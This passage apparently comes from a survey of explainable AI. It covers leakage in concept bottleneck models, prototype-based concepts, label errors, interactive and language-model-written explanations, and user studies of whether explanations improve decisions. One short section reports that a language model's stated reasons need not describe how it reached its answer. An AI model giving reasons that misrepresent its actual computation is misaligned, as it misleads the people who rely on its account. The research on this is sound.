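Training the encoder without regard to the answer no longer rewards leakage, but leakage can still occur. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using images that included no fours or fives. They then trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones from the two concept values. Both concepts were absent from every image, so the predictor should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

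This happens because a concept's value also reflects how close an image comes to having the concept. An untidy nine may look more like a four than a zero does, so the encoder gives it a slightly higher value for "is a four". In the experiment, that value correlated strongly (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone separated odd from even digits 86% of the time.

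Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. They created data with three independent yes-or-no properties and trained models to predict whether at least two were present. A network given the true values of only two properties reached an AUC of 0.875. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third property.

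Adding a spare, unnamed value for the missing property did not solve the problem. The spare value did not consistently match that property across training runs, and the named values remained impure. Forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated did not work either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other, as x and x² do when x is distributed symmetrically around zero.

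A more direct remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with decimal values and fell to about 0.5 with rounded ones, as it should with unrelated concepts. Rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty, so the paper recommends running the encoder several times with random variation, rounding each result and averaging the final answers.

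Rounding works less well when there are many concepts. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish 1,024 kinds of image, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless random concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. They also suggest using leakage as a diagnostic. If decimal values predict the answer much better than rounded ones, the list of concepts probably lacks something important, and a domain expert may be able to identify what is missing.

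### Should a model leak on purpose?

People can use only a limited number of concepts, about 32 according to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2023). Following that study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) placed the concepts in a scrollable list so that participants did not see them all at once. But a list short enough to read will often omit something the answer depends on. The developer then has to accept a less accurate model or give the model the missing information in another way.

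Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues for allowing leakage. He trained models to recognise 200 bird species using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A strict bottleneck model was right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which gave its predictor 500 unnamed values as well as the 22 concepts, was right 73.3% of the time and detected the named concepts about as well as the strict model.

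He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means the unnamed values contain whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the named concepts. Localisation means what a named concept contributes to the answer stays in the value that a user would change. To encourage both, he adds a training penalty for wrong answers the model gives after a program replaces every named concept with its true value. With this penalty, corrections improved the hybrid model's answers, which they had not reliably done before.

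A common objection is that nobody can reconstruct the model's reasoning if part of it has no name. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts gives only a partial explanation anyway, with or without leakage. This reply seems inadequate, because anyone can recompute a strict bottleneck's answer, right or wrong, from the rounded values on the screen, but nobody can do so when there are 500 unnamed values.

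His other evidence comes from the predictor's weights. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and strict models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the strict model. So the hybrid model gives the named concepts similar prominence, but comparing the top five does not show how much the 500 smaller contributions add up to.

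Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, show a limit of his own proposal in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (October 2026). They prove that a true correction can make a model's predictions worse by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. A developer therefore cannot certify a model by checking these two conditions. The earlier paper had already warned that they could not guarantee useful corrections without a suitable predictor.

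Verghese and colleagues are most concerned about partial corrections, because few users will check every concept. The two-concept sparrow model from the previous section shows how these can do harm even without leakage. Suppose a Savannah sparrow has a striped chest and a warm eyebrow, and the encoder misses both. The model gives "Savannah" a probability of 0.27. A user who corrects only the eyebrow makes the answer worse, lowering the probability to 0.12. Correcting the stripes as well raises it to 0.73.

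To see how common this is, the researchers trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the orders at some point raised it above its level with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the error reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Both percentages count increases of any size, and most were small. The added penalty also cut the average worst increase by 93%. Harm was more common when the chosen concepts left more of the answer unexplained, which is also when leakage improves accuracy most.

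### Showing what a concept refers to

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents a model meant to let users check a concept's meaning for themselves. The model detects concepts by comparing parts of an image with a fixed set of example pictures, called prototypes.

1. A segmentation program cuts the image into parts, such as the hair in a portrait.
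2. An encoder finds the prototype that each part most resembles.
3. The part takes on the concepts listed for that prototype, for instance "blond hair" and "wavy hair".
4. The predictor computes the answer from these concepts, rounded to yes or no.

The prototypes and their concepts form a table that a person can read before using the model. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means "looks like one of these two pictures". A user who finds a picture of a 1 listed as "digit 5" can correct the entry or delete the prototype, which fixes the error for every future image. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this by training on deliberately mislabeled digits. Correcting the faulty entries raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

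The model was about as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck model on digits and birds. On celebrity faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary model. More prototypes would make it more accurate but would give people a longer table to check.

A neural network still computes how similar an image is to a prototype, so a user can see the prototype but not which of its features produced the match. Cutting the image into parts helps, because anything outside a part cannot affect the concepts detected in it. However, the researchers used whole photographs for the birds, so a user who sees an entire bird listed under "striped chest" can't tell whether the model responds to the chest, the wings or the reeds in the background.

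This work and Espinosa Zarlenga's differ in their priorities. His hybrid model suits tasks where accuracy matters most and the named concepts are a useful supplement. A radiologist who has to catch the model's errors by checking its concepts needs those concepts to determine the model's decision, and has more reason to accept some loss of accuracy.

An auditor can also test concepts from outside the model. Mollapour and colleagues alter regions of a retinal image, record how much the value for a concept such as "lesion" changes, and fit a local surrogate to the results. If the value depends mostly on regions outside the lesion, the name is misleading. For concepts from the program that outlines structures, the surrogate accounted for about 85% of the variation in the concept's value. The concept detector could still be wrong, because that figure only measures how well the surrogate imitates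 it. The audit works much like LIME, so its results also depend on how it alters the image and weights the altered copies.

### Faults in the labels and examples

A mismatch between a concept and its name can start in the training labels. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that in Koh and colleagues' version of the bird data, each species has one fixed set of labels for 112 concepts. A photograph taken from behind is therefore labelled "striped chest" if the species has one, even though the chest is not visible. To predict that label, the encoder must use other features, such as the wings or the overall look of the species.

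The profiles also affect experiments on corrections. Each species has its own profile, so a program that replaces all the detected values with the "true" ones in effect gives the model the species. A person who reports only what is visible in the photograph may give different values, and those corrections may help less.

For methods such as TCAV, the user's example pictures define the concept. If all the striped examples are animals on grassland and the random pictures are mostly indoor scenes, the resulting direction may represent grass as much as stripes. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the choice of example dataset strongly affected the explanations of the same model. They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, so it is doubtful that the model uses those concepts to recognise the classes.

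Labels from vision-language models introduce their own errors. Debole and colleagues compared such labels with reference labels for three sets of images. In the table, precision is the share of the model's labels of a given kind that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference labels of that kind that the model reproduces.

| Images | Best labelling model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
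| Computer-generated shapes | CLIP | 32% | 30% |
| Celebrity faces | LLaVA | 69% | 67% |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 97% | 90% |

The poor result for simple shapes and colours is surprising, since these models have surely learned the words for them. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images differ too much from the photographs the models were trained on.

A bottleneck model can give good answers despite such labels. On the shapes, where the task was to find a red pill, a label-free model scored 0.96 out of 1 for its answers but only 0.31 for its concepts. A model trained on the reference labels scored 0.99 for both. A developer who looked only at the answers would hardly notice the difference, but a user who relied on the concepts would often be misled. Bogani and colleagues suggest that wrongly detected concepts may also reduce trust in the model.

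To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the concepts least related to the answer, and checked whether the model's values for those concepts predicted the answer better than the true labels did. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on the faces was 0.41 with human labels and 0.92 with labels from Grounding DINO. On the birds, it was 0.10 with human labels and no more than 0.02 with machine labels. Human labels made the concepts more accurate but did not always reduce leakage.

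A small amount of expert work may correct much of the error. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), Debole, Passerini and colleagues have experts label a sample of images, then estimate the concepts in each remaining image from the labelled images that a vision-language model places near it. They report more accurate concepts than with machine labels alone, even when experts labelled only 1% of the data. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, so experts can be asked about the concepts where it is highest. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses the same weakness without experts. It measures how reliable a language model's labels are and accounts for this during training.

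### Concepts without a human name

All these methods start from words that people already have, but a model may use a pattern that no word describes. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only the directions that another network could learn from example positions and that were unusual compared with patterns in human games.

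Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn these concepts. They solved a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles based on the same concepts, and then solved a new set. All four scored higher on the last set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. With so few players and no comparison group, practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the gain.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without definitions. This reverses the usual test of alignment, since the person's idea has to match the model's concept. The puzzles test this only through the moves a player chooses, and two players could choose the same move with different ideas in mind.

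In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and models need new words for concepts like these, which they do not yet share. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied. People already understood both ideas, so this shows that a model can learn a new word for a human concept. Teaching people a word for one of the model's own concepts would also require a test like the grandmasters' puzzles to check that they had understood it.

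## What can a person do with an interactive explanation?

A birdwatcher who changes "striped chest" from absent to present and reads the new answer is using an interactive explanation. That kind of intervention needs a model built around concepts, but people can question, test and correct other models too. A loan officer can ask a question or try a different debt figure without changing the bank's model, but marking a reason as wrong or rewriting a rule may change the scores of thousands of other applicants.

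### Asking questions

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes TalkToModel, a program that answers typed questions about any model that classifies rows of a table. In one example, the model predicts diabetes, and a user asks what it predicts for patients older than 30 and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. TalkToModel goes through four steps to answer.

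1. A language model translates the question into commands: select the patients over 30, predict, add 10 to each BMI, and predict again.
2. The program runs these commands on the diabetes model and its data.
3. It puts the results into prewritten sentences. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group as it stands and for 69.9% after the change.
4. It stores the selection, so that the user can ask a follow-up question about "them". For this group, BMI has an average importance rank of 2.86 among eight features, where 1 is the most important.

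The language model only translates the question into a command language. Slack and colleagues built the replies from prewritten sentences so that no reply could contain invented results. They also blocked any translation that would break the command language's grammar, so every translation can run.

A command may run and still answer a different question from the one the user asked. The best translator reproduced the reference commands exactly for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset. For questions that combined commands in ways absent from its training, the figure was 24% to 51%. Exact matching is a strict test because differently written commands can have the same result. The replies also restate the group and the change, so a careful user can notice a mistranslation.

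For questions about reasons, TalkToModel computes several LIME explanations with different neighbourhood widths and one KernelSHAP explanation. Unless the user asks for a particular method, it shows the explanation that does best on a faithfulness test. The test adds small random changes to the k features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output moves:

Fudge(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k features)|

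The explanation's total is the sum of these values for k from 1 to half the number of features. This means users don't have to choose a method, but like a deletion test, it favours explanations based on its own definition of importance, which here is sensitivity to small changes. An officer could also see LIME weights for one applicant and Shapley values for the next without realising that they measure different things.

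### Explanations written by language models

In later systems, a language model writes the explanation, and many of these systems compute attributions first for the model to put into words. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, name XAIstories, Explingo and several others that turn SHAP values into prose. Their test system explains forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. The prompt contains the forecast, the input features, the forecasting model's typical error and the SHAP values in order of size, and the language model replies with at most six bullet points. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, instead gave GPT-5.6 Sol pictures of explanation charts and some context. They point out that a dialogue system relies on its users knowing what to ask, whereas a written summary can accompany a chart without the user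 asking anything.

A text of this kind can be false in several ways. If the SHAP values misdescribe the model, a text that reports them accurately will repeat the error. The language model can miscopy a number, reverse a sign, leave out an important feature or, if it works from a picture, misread the chart. It can also add a reason of its own, such as attributing a high forecast to cold weather. Cold weather might explain the household's consumption, but the electricity model's only inputs are the previous seven weeks' consumption, the week number and the number of public holidays.

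High ratings do not rule out these errors. Lukassen and colleagues report that developers had evaluated earlier systems only through users' ratings, comprehension surveys and automated grading. In a 2025 study by the same group, 660 such texts scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. A text with a reversed sign could still be plausible and coherent. Automated graders may also miss the mistake, since earlier research cited in the paper found that language models were worse at checking numbers than at judging general quality.

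The 2026 experiments tested usefulness, not faithfulness, but one result shows how even an accurate text could mislead. When the researchers fed the electricity model inputs unlike its training data, the explanatory texts made those inputs sound reasonable. Language models judging the forecasts then seemed less able to flag the unreliable ones. SHAP values divide a forecast among the input features even when the model cannot handle the input, so a text could report every value correctly and still not warn that the forecast is unreliable.

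Other systems have a language model generate its own reasons without computing attributions. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) argues for explanations that prioritize communication over technical transparency. It imagines a hospital system that recommends reducing a patient's medication, and contrasts the system's SHAP values (+0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function) with a fluent explanation that recommends the reduction because the patient's blood pressure has been good and her kidney function has declined.

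The fluent version is easier to follow, but it does not match the SHAP values. It leaves out age, which has the second-largest value. It also presents blood pressure and kidney function as two reasons for the same recommendation, although their values have opposite signs, so one of them must have counted against it. The explanation may be medically sound, and a doctor could judge whether it is, but it would give the doctor a false idea of what the system based its recommendation on.

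Truss and colleagues argue that explanations written this way are unfaithful because they are not grounded in feature attributions. Their experiment measured how well people felt they understood the charts and how much they trusted the model, so it did not test this claim.

A language model can also make the recommendation itself and then state its reasons. Those reasons are also output from the model, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached the recommendation. Gurnee and colleagues found a sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model copied an unrelated sentence. This shows that a model's text can omit part of its computation, but not how often its stated reasons are wrong.

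A loan officer could test a model's stated reason by changing the applicant's details and running the model again. If the stated reason for recommending refusal is high debt, the officer can lower the debt and see whether the recommendation changes. The officer can also change only the postcode. If that changes the recommendation while the stated reason is still high debt, the reason was at best incomplete.

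### Varying the input

What-if tools make such changes easy for any model. The user edits a value, and the program reruns the model and shows the new output. Slack and colleagues mention the What-If Tool, a dashboard for this kind of analysis. In TalkToModel, the user can make the same kind of change, such as raising a BMI, by typing a question.

When the officer edits a file and reruns the model, the new output is the model's actual answer for that file, so faithfulness is not in doubt. But each run covers only one edited file, and the officer has to decide which edits to try. Changing entries one at a time can miss an effect that needs two changes, and a file with forty entries has 780 possible pairs.

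The edited file must also be consistent. Suppose the model uses both an applicant's debt and the ratio of debt to income. If the officer lowers the debt from 30,000 to 10,000 and the program doesn't update the ratio, the model scores an applicant who cannot exist. A good tool recalculates the ratio whenever the officer changes the debt.

Changing a whole group at once can hide what happens to individuals. In the diabetes example, the share of patients with a positive prediction rose by 16.7 percentage points. This is a net change, so some predictions may have switched from positive to negative while more switched the other way.

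### Correcting the reasons

A user who finds that a model is right for a bad reason cannot fix the model by trying different inputs. An early program called EluciDebug let people repair a simple email classifier directly. It listed the words the classifier used to tell work messages from personal ones, and users could raise or lower each word's weight (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*).

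A neural network has no such list of weights to adjust, so the correction has to go through training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with a mask, a table A that has an entry for every feature of every training case. The entry is 1 if a person has marked the feature as irrelevant to that case, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σ y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [ A(n,d) × ∂(Σₖ log ŷ(n,k)) / ∂x(n,d) ]² + λ₂ Σ θ²

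where n stands for the training case, k for the possible answer and d for the feature. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, with y as the correct answer and ŷ as the model's probability. The last term discourages large parameters θ, which is also common practice. The middle term is new. It takes the slope of the model's log-probabilities with respect to each feature and penalises it wherever the mask is 1.

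Suppose that for one application the slope is 0.6 for average house prices in the applicant's postcode and 0.5 for debt, and an officer has marked house prices as irrelevant. The slope for house prices adds λ₁ × 0.36 to the total, and the slope for debt adds nothing. If training reduces the slope for house prices to 0.1, the penalty falls to λ₁ × 0.01. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is much too large, the correct answers have little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

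The method was tested on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures and only 55% of the test pictures. The same network reached 96% on a version of the test without squares. With the squares masked in training, it reached that accuracy even on test pictures with squares.

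Masking every case would be a lot of work and may not be necessary. In a simpler experiment with coloured pictures, masks for 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to make the network switch rules, as long as every training batch included some of them. If nobody knows which features to mask, a program can mask the ones the first model relied on most, train a second model, and repeat. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons.

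In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) build such corrections into a cycle called explanatory interactive learning. The program picks a case and shows the user its prediction and an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right answer. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not matter. The program then retrains the model and picks another case.

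The marks can be used in training through a penalty like the one above or through counterexamples, which are copies of the case with the same answer but the marked part scrambled. Counterexamples work with any model, even one without slopes. On pictures of clothing with a misleading square, one counterexample per training picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the penalty. A program simulated the user in this test and marked every misleading part correctly, which a real user might not do.

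A correction can lower measured accuracy. One image classifier had learned to recognise horses partly by a source tag in the corner of some photographs. After corrections it no longer focused on the tag, but its test accuracy was 73%, against 78% without them. Using such a clue raises a model's score on a test set that contains the same clue, so a fall in accuracy does not show that the correction failed.

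The researchers' main case was a network that identified diseased sugar beet leaves with 99% accuracy from images that recorded many wavelengths of light. It relied partly on the agar, the jelly under the leaf samples. Correcting the network reduced its accuracy to 95% on images with the original background. When the researchers replaced the background with an average colour, the corrected network did better than the original, with 87% against 81% for one choice of colour and 82% against 50% for another. For ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, they could not completely remove the network's reliance on the background.

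The penalty acts only on slopes at the training cases, so a model could satisfy it and still use the marked feature elsewhere. If the explanation no longer shows the feature after retraining, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has stopped using it. Changing the feature and checking the output, as both groups of researchers did, is a better test.

Teso and colleagues list principles for such systems, including that users should be able to undo their changes easily and see what effect they had, and that the system should always follow their feedback. They know of no general method that satisfies all the principles. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty because people's marks may be imprecise. This makes sense when one officer's mistake could affect every applicant, but the penalty does not guarantee that a correct mark takes full effect.

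### Editing the explanation together

Marking a reason as wrong does not specify what the model should do instead. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets users write the rule they want. Its program, CoExplain, shows a neural network's behaviour as a decision tree that users can edit. CoExplain trains the first tree to imitate the network's predictions, so the tree is a surrogate for the whole model and can be wrong in places.

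The opposite conversion, from the user's tree to a network, copies the tree's structure. Suppose an officer writes "refuse if debt is at least 30,000; otherwise refuse if there are two or more late payments; otherwise approve". The table shows how the resulting network processes an applicant with a debt of 20,000 and three late payments.

| Layer | What it computes | Values for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
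| 1 | Each test and its opposite | High debt 0, not high 1; late payments 1, none or one 0 |
| 2 | Each path through the tree, joining two tests p and q with max(0, p + q − 1) | High debt 0; not high but late 1; neither 0 |
| 3 | Each answer, adding the paths that lead to it up to a maximum of 1 | Refuse 1, approve 0 |

The network gives the same answer as the tree, but a program can now train it. To make this training possible, smooth curves replace the yes-or-no tests in the first layer, so an input close to a threshold can produce a value between 0 and 1.

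The user can then ask for improvements. The cautious option adjusts only the thresholds, such as the 30,000, and the user can lock any that should stay. The other option retrains the whole network, including spare units that had no effect before, and produces a new tree that may have more branches or use other features. In both cases CoExplain shows its version beside the user's and lists the changes, and the user can accept all or part of it. Training minimises

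L = L_data + λ_b × L_behaviour + λ_t × L_topology

where the three terms measure errors on past cases, disagreement with the answers of the user's tree, and the number of edits that separate the two trees. Two sliders on the screen set λ_b and λ_t.

Full retraining brings back the problem of faithfulness. The network no longer has to match any tree exactly, so the new tree on the screen is again only an approximation of it. An officer who wrote the original rule may not realise that the model now behaves in ways the displayed rule does not describe.

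People may also write rules that make the model worse. Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 university students write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over a more accurate suggested rule. They wanted help with numerical thresholds, such as a normal resting blood pressure, but wanted to keep the structure they had written. The similarity sliders let users keep that structure, but also give their mistaken beliefs more influence over the model. In a bank, editing a rule this way would amount to changing lending policy, and someone would have to approve it.

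### Weighing the evidence for each option

So far the person has been responding to an answer the system has already given. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, thinks the system shouldn't start with an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he imagines two friends. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and that defending one answer makes people fixate on it. He calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

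His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without ranking them. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can look at the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

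Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, the best decisions came from those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

A program needs some way to compute the evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which for an option h and a fact x is

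woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive value means that the fact is more common when h is true, and so supports h. The table gives invented figures for the option "this applicant will default".

| Fact about the applicant | Among those who default | Among those who repay | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60% | 20% | log 3 = 1.10 |
| High debt | 50% | 25% | log 2 = 0.69 |
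| More than five years in the job | 20% | 50% | log 0.4 = −0.92 |

The total is positive, so on balance the evidence supports default, but default may still be unlikely. If one applicant in ten defaults, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9. The three facts multiply these odds by 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4, which gives 2.4 to 9, or a probability of 21%. An officer who only compared the evidence for and against would overestimate the risk. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by using three price classes with equal numbers of houses in each, but a bank can't choose how many of its applicants default.

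Adding the weights also assumes that the facts are independent within each group. If late payments and high debt usually occur together, the total counts much of the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues multiply each weight by an importance that the user sets. For example, a dermatologist would give dense hair around a lesion an importance of zero, even if the program assigned it a large weight.

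With only two options, evaluative AI differs less from an ordinary explanation. Evidence for default is evidence against repayment, so the officer sees the same list for either option, with the signs reversed. The main difference is that evaluative AI gives no recommendation. With several diagnoses, the lists can differ, and a doctor may find that a fact supporting one diagnosis supports another more strongly. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies evaluative AI to skin-cancer images, using named concepts as the evidence.

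The model still influences the user when the tool leaves out its recommendation. If the skin-lesion tool fails to highlight the correct diagnosis, the doctor may never look at the evidence for it. The user can also infer a recommendation by finding the option with the most evidence in its favour.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting or rejecting one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that decision-makers may prefer a recommendation because it is easier. Miller therefore proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. A difficult diagnosis fits these conditions better than a routine loan application does.

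## Do local explanations improve decisions in experiments with lay people?

It is easy to mistake the effect of a model's advice for the effect of the explanation that comes with it. Suppose one group judges loan applications unaided, while another sees a model's recommendations with a chart of Shapley values. If the second group is more accurate, the recommendations alone could account for the difference. To measure the effect of the chart, the experimenter needs a third group that sees the same recommendations without the chart.

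In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out another problem with earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit. In those experiments, the model alone did better than the people who worked with it. The table gives four of their examples.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
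| Predicting income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Nutrition questions | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

On all four tasks, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer from the model. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy just by getting people to accept more answers, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

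### Showing people the whole calculation

If explanations fail because they misdescribe the model, people should do better when they can see the model's own calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment. All participants could see all eight features of each apartment.

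In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature calculation were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because its predictions were better on average than the participants' adjusted ones.

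The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there are, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the calculation corrected this error less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

Two further experiments suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants estimated every price before they encountered the model, those who later saw its calculation corrected its errors as well as those who didn't. In the last experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the calculation again led to smaller corrections among participants who got no warning, but made no significant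 difference among those who did.

A list of coefficients describes the whole model, so these experiments did not test a local explanation. A chart for this one apartment would have shown that its three bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the predicted price, which might have drawn attention to the problem. But the experiments show that a faithful and readable description of a model can make people worse at catching its mistakes.

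### Highlighting the words behind an answer

Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments on tasks where people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with advice from the model that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with advice that was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 people in each group.

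The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw one of these explanations:

- The top-one explanation used LIME to highlight the words that counted most towards the model's answer.
- The top-two explanation also highlighted the words that counted towards the opposite answer, in another colour.
- The adaptive explanation highlighted both sets of words when the model's confidence was low, and only the first set when it was high.

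In another version of the adaptive explanation, one of the researchers chose the phrases to highlight, to test whether better explanations would help. No program could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence. Adding LIME highlights did not change this significantly (88%). None of the explanations, including those people had written or selected, significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

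On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, the top-one explanation made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy. Because the model's advice was right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point when it was right makes up for a loss of about five points when it was wrong.

With the book reviews, by contrast, the top-one explanation raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing confidence alone when the model was wrong. Most people could judge these particular reviews correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the model make obvious mistakes and learned to discount it. The adaptive explanation made people agree with the model less often when the model's confidence was low, as intended, but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

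### Heatmaps and written rationales

Language models can now write reasons for their answers, which raises the question of whether prose works better than highlighting. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both on visual puzzles, but only written reasons on LSAT questions. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, which the participant chooses from eight options.

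To make a heatmap, a program covers one small square of the puzzle at a time and records how much the model's score for its answer changes. Like LIME, this method probes the model around a single case. A written rationale, by contrast, is text the language model generates to explain its answer, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer.

In the first study, 27 master's students answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and finally after seeing either a heatmap or a rationale. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

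| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants' accuracy rose after they saw the model's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. When the model's answer was wrong, participants were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation, so it did not help them catch errors. When the answer was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. The study compared the same advice with and without an explanation, but 27 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had not calculated beforehand how many participants they would need.

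The second study divided 100 students into five groups. The group without advice solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The other four groups saw the model's answer, which was right 60% of the time, either alone or with a heatmap, a rationale or the model's probability for each option. These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Error recovery was 16.2% with rationales and 37.5% with probabilities, but the differences between groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

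This study does not cleanly compare explanations, because the groups received different advice. The rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the heatmaps and probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for these puzzles. The group that saw only answers received half of them from each model. The researchers also chose puzzles separately for each group so that every group would see six right answers and four wrong ones. As a result, some groups may have had harder puzzles.

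People did not use all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, rather than the participants' 60.5%, if a program had replaced their answers with the model's whenever the model's most likely option led the next by more than ten percentage points. The researchers have not tried this rule with new participants.

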